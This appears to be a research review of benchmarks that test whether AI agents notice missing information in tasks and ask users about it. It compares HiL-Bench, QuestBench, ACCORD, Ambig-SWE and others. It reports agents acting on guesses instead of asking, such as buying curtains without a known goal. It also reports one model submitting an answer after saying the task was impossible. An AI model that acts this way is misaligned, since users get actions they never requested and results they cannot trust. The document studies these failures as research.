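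The model scores each segment for criticality (would a wrong value make the task fail?) and guessability (could the agent recover the right value by itself?). Both scores can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and they combine into a priority score:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In a payroll task, the name of the output file has a criticality of 1, because a file with the wrong name fails the check. Nothing else reveals the name, so its guessability is 0 and its priority is 1. The name of the attendance file to read is just as critical, but the agent might find it by listing the folder, so its guessability and priority are both 0.5. A detail that any agent would assume by default has a priority of 0.

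These scores are a language model's predictions, and they only help to select segments for removal. The classification depends on what the agent does in step 3. After each run, the researchers record which of the task's checkpoints the agent has passed, and call this the terminal state. The classes are:

- outcome-critical, if the agent fails every run;
- divergent, if it succeeds at least once but the runs end in different states;
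- benign, if it succeeds every time and always ends in the same state.

Removing a detail from a request sometimes leaves a different but complete request. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", the agent can carry out the new request perfectly and still fail the original checks. When every run fails in the same way, a language model judges whether the agent completed the shortened request. If it did, the researchers discard that request because it is a new task.

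The published collection has 285 incomplete variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The researchers chose this mix, so it doesn't show how often real requests lack something essential.

The collection uses deletion only, but Pu and colleagues also tried replacing a detail with vague wording. One office task specified an exact shade of sky blue for a spreadsheet's header cells. Deletion left an instruction to change the background colour, and the vague version asked for "a specific shade of blue". Across the office tasks, vague wording produced 173 outcome-critical variants and deletion produced 146. The researchers suggest that a phrase such as "the file" encourages an agent to guess confidently, whereas a completely missing detail is easier to notice.

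### Results with and without questions

Pu and colleagues then gave agents a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-4.1 played the user, who had the original request and supplied the removed details when an agent asked about them. The agents also received a message that the task might be missing critical information, so the results show what agents can do after a warning.

The table shows results for 100 MCP-Atlas tasks, each with one incomplete variant. A task counts as completed if the agent succeeds in at least one of three runs.

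| Model | Complete request | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Questions per run that included any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 1.10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 1.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 1.05 |

The three scores are 100% because the researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each completed at least once. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the drop to 47% somewhat overstates the effect of the missing information. The comparison between the two incomplete conditions doesn't have this problem.

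The gains came mostly from the outcome-critical variants, of which Opus 4.5 completed 14% without questions and 70% with them. Its completion rate rose from 73% to 77% on divergent variants and from 90% to 100% on benign ones. Results also varied with the type of information missing. Without questions, Opus 4.5 completed between 37% and 42% of the tasks that lacked a goal, constraint or input, but 92% of those that lacked background context, though there were only about a dozen of these.

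Asking helped less on the other benchmarks. Averaged over the models, the completion rate rose from 30% to 37% on the incomplete office tasks and from 73% to 79% on the coding tasks.

Agents that could ask sometimes did better when more context was missing. When Opus 4.5 could not ask, it completed 61% of the MCP-Atlas tasks with one segment removed and 39% of those with two. When it could ask, it completed 74% and 81%. Three of the other four models also did better with two segments missing than with one, mostly by small margins. Two missing details may be easier to notice than one, but the two groups were small and contained different tasks.

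The researchers also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. In the "busy executive" condition, they told it to interrupt only if it would otherwise make a factual error, and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. In the "supervisor" condition, they told it that the user was waiting to answer questions and that it should not guess. The scores below are the average share of checkpoints passed over 300 runs. Without questions, the score was 39.3%.

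| Description of the user | Questions asked | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 62.6% |
| Supervisor | 266 | 64.9% |
| Available but working on other things | 241 | 63.1% |
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% |

The executive condition cut the number of questions by more than half and the gain from asking by about a third, compared with the supervisor condition. Sonnet 4.5 was also somewhat selective, using the question tool 0.99 times per run on outcome-critical tasks with a supervisor and 0.22 times on benign tasks with an executive. An agent that can make this distinction has some sense of which inputs matter, but it still has to work out separately whether a question is worth asking.

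### Other reasons for failure

An agent may fail a task because it lacks information, but it may also fail because the task is too difficult, because it lacks a skill, or because it is unlucky. To rule out these other causes, a researcher has to know how the same agent performs when it has all the information it needs.

In TheAgentCompany, difficulty can look like missing context. Agents rarely completed its tasks in full, so Pu and colleagues chose tasks on which agents passed at least half of the checkpoints. On four of the 13 chosen tasks, no reference model achieved full completion, even with the complete request. If an agent fails every run of an incomplete variant of one of these four, that variant can count as outcome-critical even if the removed detail made no difference. For the 40 office variants in that class, the models completed only 45% to 63% of the original tasks, so it is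 unsurprising that asking questions raised completion rates on the variants only to between 15% and 20%.

Lack of skill is easier to identify when another agent succeeds with the same information. In *Blind Spots*, GLM-5.2 usually solved the task of logging in with a token, while Qwen3.5-9B never did. The instruction was enough for one model, so the other's problem was probably skill. The qutebrowser task is harder to classify because the agent was unsure of the exact name of a Chromium setting. The name is ordinary programming knowledge for a model that remembers it from training, but a missing fact for one that doesn't. The removal test can settle the question in practice, because if supplying the name makes the agent succeed, the name was what it lacked. The user might not know the name either, so the agent would do better to look it up in the documentation.

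Chance is hardest to rule out when an agent is unreliable even on the complete task. If an agent completes that task one time in three and a researcher removes an irrelevant detail, it will still fail three runs in a row about 30% of the time, and the detail will appear outcome-critical. The divergent class has a similar problem, since runs of a complete task can also end in different states. A fairer test would run the complete and reduced versions many times each and compare their success rates.

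Pu and colleagues also distinguish missing information from semantic ambiguity, where a request has several valid readings that each lead to a complete answer. By that definition, the request for a report on active customers is ambiguous, but a single missing fact determines which report the user wants. Their example of a missing constraint, "List top customers", is ambiguous in the same way, since "top" could refer to revenue or to the number of purchases. An agent can often resolve either problem by asking the user. However, missing information is easier to notice when it leaves the agent unable to compute any answer.

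### Information the agent has but doesn't use

An agent can also fail when the fact it needs is already in its context. The removal test misses this because taking away a fact the agent ignores changes nothing, so the fact appears not to matter. A more useful test is to repeat the fact just before the agent acts and see whether the result improves.

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in write actions, such as placing an order or deleting an email, which change something outside the agent and are often hard to undo. It calls information incomplete if the agent has not obtained what it needs before a write action, and overlooked if the agent has seen it but acts against it.

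In the main example, a user asks a shopping agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing. An agent that orders everything in the cart without looking at the contents has incomplete information. If it displays the contents and still orders everything, it has overlooked the three extra items. The agent doesn't need to ask the user anything in either case.

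The researchers examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks, ALFWorld and AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps.

| Main cause of failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete information | 11 | 8 |
| Overlooked information | 10 | 20 |
| Other | 9 | 2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 classified the AppWorld failures. Its "other" category included faulty reasoning, misuse of tools, misread instructions and giving up too early. In one failure caused by incomplete information, the user asked the agent to delete a payment card from all the apps, and it deleted the card from one without checking the rest.

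For ALFWorld, a simple program assigned a cause to each failure. It counted information as overlooked if the agent saw the right object but didn't pick it up, clean it or put it in the right place. Some of those failures may have been poor planning, so the figure of 20 is probably too high. All the shares are rough because they are based on 30 failures per benchmark.

ACCORD is also the name of the researchers' remedy. Before each write action, a second agent reviews the proposed action and the record so far. It picks out relevant facts that the first agent has already seen and uses read-only commands to look up any that are missing. If the evidence conflicts with the proposed action, it blocks the action and gives the first agent the evidence. On the harder set of AppWorld tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate from 42.0% to 62.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73.4% to 84.2%. (For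 ALFWorld, the second agent supplies a description of the current state and doesn't approve or reject anything.)

Timing seems to matter more than the amount of information gathered. On the easier AppWorld tasks, GPT-5-mini completed 63.7% with no help. Telling it to explore the apps before starting lowered this slightly, to 61.9%, while telling it to inspect actual content instead of guessing raised it to 69.6%. Both instructions together brought it to 72.0%, and the full method brought it to 78.0%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that facts gathered at the start are easily buried by the time the agent needs them, and that an agent can't know what to look for until it is considering a particular action.

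This suggests that an agent that notices a possible gap should first check what it has already seen, then search the files and tools it can reach, and only then ask the user. Asking about something already on the screen wastes the user's time and leaves the agent's real problem unsolved.

### Identifying one missing variable

The removal test requires a complete request. When a request is incomplete, an agent can instead imagine different values for an unknown fact and check whether they would change the answer. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) is a benchmark built around a formal version of this idea.

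QuestBench treats a problem as a set of variables, constraints that relate them, some known values and a target variable to solve for. A problem is underspecified if the constraints and known values don't determine the target. A set of variables is sufficient if knowing their values would determine the target. Every underspecified problem in QuestBench has a sufficient set of one variable, so one well-chosen question is enough to make it solvable.

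In the paper's simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the target is the number she has now. With x₀ for the eggs she started with, x₁ for the eggs she ate and y for the eggs left, the problem becomes

y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1.

The model chooses between asking for x₀, asking for x₁ and asking nothing. Asking for x₀ solves the problem, while asking for x₁ is useless because its value is known. If the text also said that Janet had started with two full boxes of six, the model could work out the unstated value of x₀, and the right choice would be to ask nothing.

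QuestBench includes school mathematics problems written in words or as equations, logic puzzles about a person's traits, and planning problems about stacking blocks. In the logic puzzles, the model has to find the one unknown trait that would settle whether, for example, Alice is pleasant. In the planning problems, it has to find the one unknown fact about the starting position that would determine the shortest plan.

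The models did well on mathematics and poorly on logic and planning. OpenAI's o1-preview chose a correct question for 91% of the word problems, 50% of the logic puzzles and 42% of the planning problems. The logic and planning tasks were not inherently hard for a computer, since a simple search program that explored up to ten steps found a correct question for 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 94% of the planning problems. These experiments ended in March 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

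To check whether the models failed simply because they couldn't solve the underlying problems, Li and colleagues then restored the missing fact and had the models solve the complete versions. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one complete version of every logic puzzle, yet it chose a correct question for only 37% of them. For planning, the researchers kept just the problems the model could solve when complete, and its accuracy at choosing questions rose only from 47% to 54%.

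The planning result is stronger evidence than the logic puzzle result, because a model can't easily guess a working plan. A complete logic puzzle has a true-or-false answer, so a model that guesses is right half the time. Many of the puzzles also had several complete versions, and the model needed to solve only one.

The difference may arise partly because the two tasks need different kinds of search. To solve a complete logic puzzle, a model can apply the rules to the known facts until it reaches the target. To find the missing fact, it has to work backwards from the target through the rules that could lead to it, then check whether each unknown fact would settle the target both if true and if false. The results partly support this explanation. On logic puzzles, the models chose worse questions when the backward search was longer. On planning problems, the length of the search made little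 difference, but several models did worse when a random guesser would have needed more tries, which suggests they were partly guessing.

Noticing that information was missing was a different skill from naming it, with a correlation between the two of 0.09 to 0.29 across the four sets of problems. In a mixture of complete and incomplete planning problems, the models could answer "not sure" if a problem lacked information. About 42% did, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did so less than 5% of the time.

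QuestBench is easier than real work in one respect, because the model chooses from a list that contains a correct question. An agent preparing the customer report has no such list, so it has to identify "active" as a variable by itself.

### Robots that monitor their assumptions

*A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) describes an approach called assumption-alignment tracking. The designer lists in advance the assumptions behind the robot's software and writes a small program to check each one. The robot predicts its performance from the results of these checks.

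The simulated robot had to cross a maze to its charger within a time limit, using an overhead camera. Its software made a map, planned a path and controlled the wheels. The map-making software assumed, among other things, that the image was clear and that only the robot was blue. The planner assumed that a path existed, and the controller assumed that the robot moved straight when told to.

The forecast starts from how long the journey should take if every assumption holds:

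time remaining = 4 × number of path segments + 1.2 × path length ÷ top speed

The first term allows about 4 seconds per segment for turning. The robot then finds the 15 moments in its past journeys that most resemble the current one, comparing the recent results of its assumption checks, its speed and its progress. For each moment, it has a record of how much longer the journey took than the formula predicted.

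Suppose the path has 10 segments and would take 50 seconds at top speed. The predicted time is 40 + 60 = 100 seconds. If the limit is 220 seconds, the robot succeeds if it takes no more than 2.2 times the predicted time. If 9 of the 15 similar moments came from journeys within that ratio, and all 15 count equally, the robot forecasts a 60% chance of success. The actual method gives more weight to closer matches.

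The researchers ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes while interfering with the camera and the wheels. Journeys with more violated assumptions took longer (correlations between 0.78 and 0.89). The researchers built forecasts from two of the mazes and tested them on the other two. Early in a journey, forecasts based on the assumption checks separated successes from failures better than forecasts based on progress alone, but forecasts that used both worked best overall.

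A later paper, *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023), reports similar results with a real robot arm that arranged blocks on a table. It also describes failures. In one test, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The forecast based on assumption checks stayed high because the program meant to detect moving objects didn't work properly and the robot had no past experience of such interference. The forecast based on progress fell within about 40 seconds.

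In another test, the maze robot suffered more severe wheel damage than on any past journey. It detected that its assumptions were violated but kept forecasting success for some time, because milder versions of the same fault had not stopped it before. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) addresses wrong forecasts in general by adding an estimate of whether the forecast is correct. This estimate depends partly on how much the present situation differs from the most similar past ones.

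The method also takes a lot of work. Tracking the assumptions took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the maze robot's own software. Checking only the sensors gave nearly as good a forecast with much less work. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that the number of assumptions can be "staggeringly large" for complex tasks.

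A language-model agent would face two further difficulties. It acquired its assumptions in training, so nobody wrote them down. And the robot could check most of its assumptions with a camera, but an office agent can't check what "active" means by examining the database more closely. It would have to treat that assumption as unverified until the user or a document confirmed it.

### Dependence differs between agents

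An input can be essential to one agent and unnecessary for another. A weak agent may fail a task with or without the input, so the removal test shows no dependence. A better agent succeeds only when it has the input. An even stronger agent may infer the input from other evidence and succeed either way.

The SWE-bench Pro results in LHAW show how large the differences can be. The 31 outcome-critical coding variants produced these completion rates:

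| Model | Complete request | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 0% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 39% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 26% | 52% |

Sonnet 4.5 completed nearly half of these tasks without the supposedly essential information. It may have inferred some of the missing details from the existing code, but the selection of tasks probably exaggerates its advantage over GPT-5.2. Without questions, GPT-5.2 completed none of the outcome-critical variants and all of the divergent and benign ones. This exact match suggests that GPT-5.2's own runs determined the classes. If so, the outcome-critical class includes some tasks that GPT-5.2 happened to fail three times but would have completed on another try. Its rise from 0% to 71% would then overstate the benefit of asking.

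The models performed much more similarly on MCP-Atlas, where none of the five completed more than 14% of the outcome-critical variants without asking questions. The missing details may have been harder to infer from context than those in a code repository.

A list of the inputs that success depends on, compiled with one model, can therefore be wrong for another. The list can also change when an agent gains access to another folder or tool, because the agent may then be able to look up a fact it previously had to request. Developers who train agents on such lists need to repeat the test with the agent they are training and the access it will have.

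A stronger agent still depends on the user for some context. It might find last quarter's customer report and copy its definition of "active", but if no such clue exists, it has to ask.

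## Whether agents notice a gap and ask

A question improves an agent's work only if the agent notices that a fact is missing, asks instead of assuming an answer, asks about the fact that matters, and uses the reply. An agent asked for the report on active customers could fail at any of these steps. It might not notice that "active" has two possible meanings, or it might notice and assume the more likely one. It might ask which file format the user prefers instead of what "active" means. Or it might learn that the user means customers with open accounts and still count those with recent purchases.

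If the agent gets each of the four steps right 80% of the time, it gets all four right only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Researchers can't tell from a failed task which step went wrong, so they have built tests that record the agent's questions as well as its results.

### Gaps that appear during the work

The most detailed of these tests is *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI (2026). It uses 150 coding problems from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database questions from BIRD, a benchmark in which a model answers a plain-English question by writing a query in SQL, the standard database language. Human experts put three to five gaps, called blockers, into each task. The 1,131 gaps are of three types.

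| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | Count the "quick pit stops", with no limit on how long a quick stop lasts |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | Select "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently |
| Contradictory information | 22% | Find patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric |

Many of the gaps are invisible until the agent starts work. For example, a request to filter schools by overall rating looks complete until the agent opens the database and finds seven rating columns with similar labels.

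The agent can ask questions through a tool. A language model compares each question with the task's list of gaps and returns the stored answer if the question matches a gap. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". It rejects questions that are too broad, and it answers only one part of a question that covers several gaps. A human colleague would usually be more flexible, so the benchmark somewhat underrates agents that combine their questions.

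Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or searching. They also required that, on every task, the models used for checking pass no more than 5% of the time without the question tool, and that at least one model pass close to 90% of the time with all the answers supplied. A model that fails one of these tasks therefore probably didn't get the information it needed, although the second check doesn't guarantee that every model has the skill to finish.

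### Scoring the questions

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, but answering 50 questions might take the user longer than doing the task. The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, therefore combines two measures:

recall = gaps the agent asked about ÷ all gaps in the task

precision = questions that targeted a gap ÷ all questions asked

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

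Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each target a different gap. Recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 and precision is 4 ÷ 50 = 0.08, so Ask-F1 is

2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ (0.08 + 0.80) ≈ 0.145.

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Their ordinary average here would be 0.44. An agent that asked four questions and found three of the five gaps would have a recall of 0.60, a precision of 0.75 and an Ask-F1 of 0.67.

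### Results for models of early 2026

The table gives the results for four models. A task counts as solved if the model solves it in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when able to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database questions** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
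| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| **Coding problems** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
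| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

Even the best model solved fewer than half as many tasks when it had to ask for the missing facts. One reason is that an agent usually has to fill every gap to solve a task. If it finds each of four gaps with a probability of 0.6, it has a 13% chance of finding all four in one run and about a 34% chance of doing so at least once in three independent runs. That is close to the 39.3% of database questions that Opus 4.6 solved. The same calculation gives far too low a figure for GPT-5.4 on database questions, where its recall was 22.7%, presumably because it found all the gaps in some tasks and none in others.

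No model found more than 37% of the gaps in the coding problems. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models' extensive knowledge of common programming practice leads them to fill gaps with standard solutions instead of identifying them. Terms in a company's database are more specialised, so missing definitions are easier to notice.

### What the task description reveals

The researchers also gave Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the databases or the accompanying business notes, so it could only read the request and ask questions. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, which often appear in the request itself.

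This is a problem for a provisional forecast made before any exploration. If an agent has an 11% chance of noticing each of four gaps, independently, it will notice none of them in about 63% of tasks. Those requests would look complete to it, so it might forecast a success rate near the 90.7% that Opus 4.6 achieved with full information. Its true chance of success without asking would be 5% or less. If it used that forecast to decide whether to ask, it would not ask.

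An agent could avoid some of these errors by inspecting the relevant files or tables before it makes a provisional forecast. The 11% figure comes from one model on one kind of task, and Opus 4.6 may have skipped some questions because it expected to find the answers in the database. Still, the size of the fall suggests that agents can't see most of these gaps from the request.

### Not noticing and not acting

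Low recall can mean that an agent didn't notice the gaps or that it noticed them and didn't ask. To find out which, Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify the causes of more than 3,600 failures.

The GPT models mostly seemed not to notice the gap. They asked few questions and usually failed because they reasoned from a false belief. Being able to ask made little difference to how they failed. When told to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" even though, according to the business notes, it did not exist in the live database.

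Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions about the databases, but only about a third of those questions targeted a gap. Without the question tool, it often explored the database but never ran the query it needed. With the tool, it did this less often, but many of the queries it then ran were wrong.

Opus 4.6 recognised a problem and failed to act on it more often than the other models did. It was the only model the researchers saw state outright that a task was impossible, and it sometimes submitted an answer anyway. When the models couldn't ask, Opus 4.6 had clear evidence that its result was wrong in 9 of the 20 database failures where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, compared with about a fifth for each of the other models. When the models could ask, the shares were much closer, at 40% for Opus 4.6 and between 29% and 35% for the others. The evidence that Claude models fail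 in a distinctive way is therefore weaker than the paper suggests.

### Acting without a goal

A more extreme experiment shows how readily agents carry on without knowing what the user wants. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 mid-task situations from three simulations: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop (an online shop). They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and kept everything else, including the record of earlier actions. The instructions allowed the agent either to take an action or to ask the user a question.

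GPT-5.6 Sol took an action in 81% of its responses in ALFWorld, 37% in ScienceWorld and 95% in WebShop. It was more likely to act when the next step seemed obvious, such as opening a cupboard after carrying an object to it. In ALFWorld, it acted in 99.7% of these responses, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or destination.

Some of these actions were harmless because they only gathered information or would have suited any likely goal, but others committed the agent to a guess. In WebShop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions, and in 920 of them it acknowledged that it didn't know the requirements but acted without asking. A language model classified all 920 as dependent on the missing goal. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user's goal was missing. Instead of asking for it, the agent reasoned that it must have selected grey curtains earlier for a reason, and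 bought them.

Liu and colleagues then tested whole tasks, with descriptions that were incomplete or contradictory instead of blank. One description shortened "Put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf". Another left out both colours from an instruction to use the red box above 150°C and the green box below it. A third added a second, conflicting size to a shopping request. An agent that asked about the missing requirement received the full original task. Across five models, agents asked no question in 82% of the 2,250 runs. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 150 runs in each condition.

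| Simulation | Success, full task | Success, damaged task, questions allowed | Success, damaged task, no questions | Runs without a question when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 94.7% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 100% |
| ScienceWorld | 84.0% | 52.0% | 35.3% | 78.7% |
| WebShop | 36.0% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 100% |

In ScienceWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 62 tasks with the full description but failed them with the damaged one, and in 59 of those failures it never asked a question. The success rates imply that it completed another 14 tasks only with the damaged description, so some of the 62 failures were due to chance rather than the missing information. Asking questions clearly helped. The model did so in only 32 of the 150 runs, yet it completed 25 more tasks than when it couldn't ask.

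Training may contribute to this behaviour. A model that learns from recorded runs can often predict the next action from what has just happened, without referring to the task. Liu and colleagues trained seven open models on such recordings and measured their attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. Overall, attention shifted from the task description to the current situation. When the researchers swapped in a new task that made the recorded action wrong, in most cases the models repeated that action more often as training went on. For Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, the rate rose from 0.6% to 14.3%.

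### Asking only when told to

The set-up can determine whether an agent asks at all. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, had GPT-4o shorten 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, removing much of the detail. They tested older models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder, under three conditions:

- Full: the agent receives the original problem.
- Hidden: the agent receives the short version, with no way to ask questions.
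- Interaction: the agent receives the short version and can question a simulated user who has the original and knows which files need changing.

The models rarely asked questions unless the instructions explicitly told them to interact, so the researchers required interaction when they measured its benefits. This requirement removes the first two steps and tests whether a model can ask useful questions and apply the answers.

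Every model solved significantly more problems when it had to ask for the missing details than it did in the hidden condition, with gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full problems, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%. DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B reached 59% and 54%. The weaker models still had trouble getting or using the details.

Another experiment tested whether the models could distinguish the short problems from the complete ones when interaction was optional. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 84%, but none of the others did well. Changing the wording of the instructions helped only a little, and the effect varied between models. Telling a reluctant agent to ask more can therefore get it to ask, but doesn't reliably teach it which requests are incomplete.

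### Asking about the facts that matter

An agent that asks many questions may still miss the important facts. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tests this with 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses or scheduling drivers. A simulated user knows facts that are missing from the request and records given to the agent. Some of these facts would change the best plan, while others are worded similarly but make no difference. Optimization software determines which facts change the plan, so the test doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of what matters.

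Four frontier models uncovered between 39% and 52% of the facts that changed the plan, and between 32% and 41% of the facts that didn't, so their questions favored the relevant facts only slightly. When facts were missing, the models' first plans broke at least one constraint in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

Zhou also found that simulated users may be too helpful. In 79 sessions with 19 people, the agent sometimes proposed an incorrect plan. When it did, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected the plan, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. People may not realise which fact the agent lacks, so an agent often needs to ask a specific question rather than present a plan and wait for a correction.

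An agent may also need to ask more than once. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in conversations with simulated users, some of whom gave vague, irrelevant or contradictory replies. The models tended to answer the original request too early, and their decisions got worse as the conversations went on. These were chat models without tools, but an agent that gets a vague reply also has to choose between asking again and going ahead.

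### Using the answer

Some failures happen after the agent has received a good answer. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems where it had asked which files to change and 38% of the others. For Qwen 3 Coder, the figures were 52% and 55%. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the problems where a model asked may have differed in difficulty from the rest. But Qwen 3 Coder also searched the code for file locations it had already been given, apparently following a fixed routine, which shows that it wasn't using the answers.

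An agent can also repeat the information without using it. Liu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B on examples that restated the task before each action. In one test, the model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

More recent models have the same problem. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested them in 3D scenes such as a hospital, a museum and a village. An agent sees the scene in first person and has up to 100 turns to complete a task. Most tasks require information from simulated characters. For example, the agent might have to find out from one character what to inspect, look at the objects, and report to another character. The best of the 12 models, Gemini 4 Argon, completed 67% of the 307 tasks.

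For six of the models, the researchers checked whether the agent had received the replies it needed. The last column of the table covers 105 tasks on which all six models had received every required reply by turn 40, which left them at least 60 turns to finish.

| Model | Failed runs | No required reply | Some required replies | All required replies | Success on the 105 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
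| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 33 | 15 | 39 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 116 | 38 | 12 | 50 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 122 | 61 | 12 | 34 | 84% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 145 | 57 | 25 | 47 | 78% |
| Kimi K3 | 175 | 65 | 23 | 65 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 177 | 55 | 21 | 79 | 67% |
| All six | 835 | 309 | 108 | 314 | |

The other 104 failed runs were on tasks that required no replies. Of the 731 failures where replies were needed, 417 (57%) lacked at least one reply and 314 (43%) had them all. In one of those 314 runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to inspect an advertising column and some canopies and report what it saw. It received the checklist at turn 13 but was still inspecting when it ran out of turns.

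Getting information and using it seem to be partly separate skills. GPT-6 Astra received none of the replies it needed in half of its failed runs, a higher share than any other model, but it had the highest success rate on the 105 tasks where all the models had the replies early. Those tasks were probably easier than average, so the failure rates of 16% to 33% may understate how hard it is to use the answers.

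Agents sometimes get no reply because they can't reach the person they need to ask. Many of the tasks tell the agent whom to find, and the hard part is getting there. In one case, GPT-6 Astra tried to speak to a staff member but was too far away. It couldn't find a path to her, so it stopped and correctly reported that the task was incomplete. Gemini 4 Argon had the same difficulty, but it walked to a crosswalk stripe beside her and got the answer. The 417 failures therefore include navigation problems as well as poor judgement about asking.

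### Scores of newer models

Models have improved quickly on HiL-Bench. GPT-5.5, which Trinh and colleagues added to their results later, found 53% of the gaps across both kinds of task, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4. In December 2026, the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page included these scores, which appear to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three runs:

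| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a combined score of only 24 in the paper, so the ranking probably uses newer runs and isn't directly comparable with the earlier results. Within the ranking, the best score is about twice Opus 4.6's. Because the checking models could rarely pass these tasks without asking, the newer models are probably getting many more of the missing facts. The ranking doesn't include their precision, so they may also be asking more unnecessary questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score fits its tendency not to ask in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

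Incomplete tasks remain much harder than complete ones. According to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon each solved more than 99% of the fully specified coding problems in SWE-Bench Pro V2. HiL-Bench uses different tasks and software, and half of it consists of database questions, but a lack of coding skill is unlikely to explain most of the gap of about 40 points between the two benchmarks.

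### Questions in real use

Anthropic studied how often its coding agent, Claude Code, asks questions in practice. The analysis covered 500,000 interactive sessions, according to figure captions reproduced by MarketNews. Claude asked more often as goals became more complex, and its questions increased faster than people's interruptions did. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic JS.

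These agents ask questions, unlike most of those in Ambig-SWE and in Liu and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that Anthropic trains Claude to ask when it is uncertain and gives Claude Code a tool for asking.

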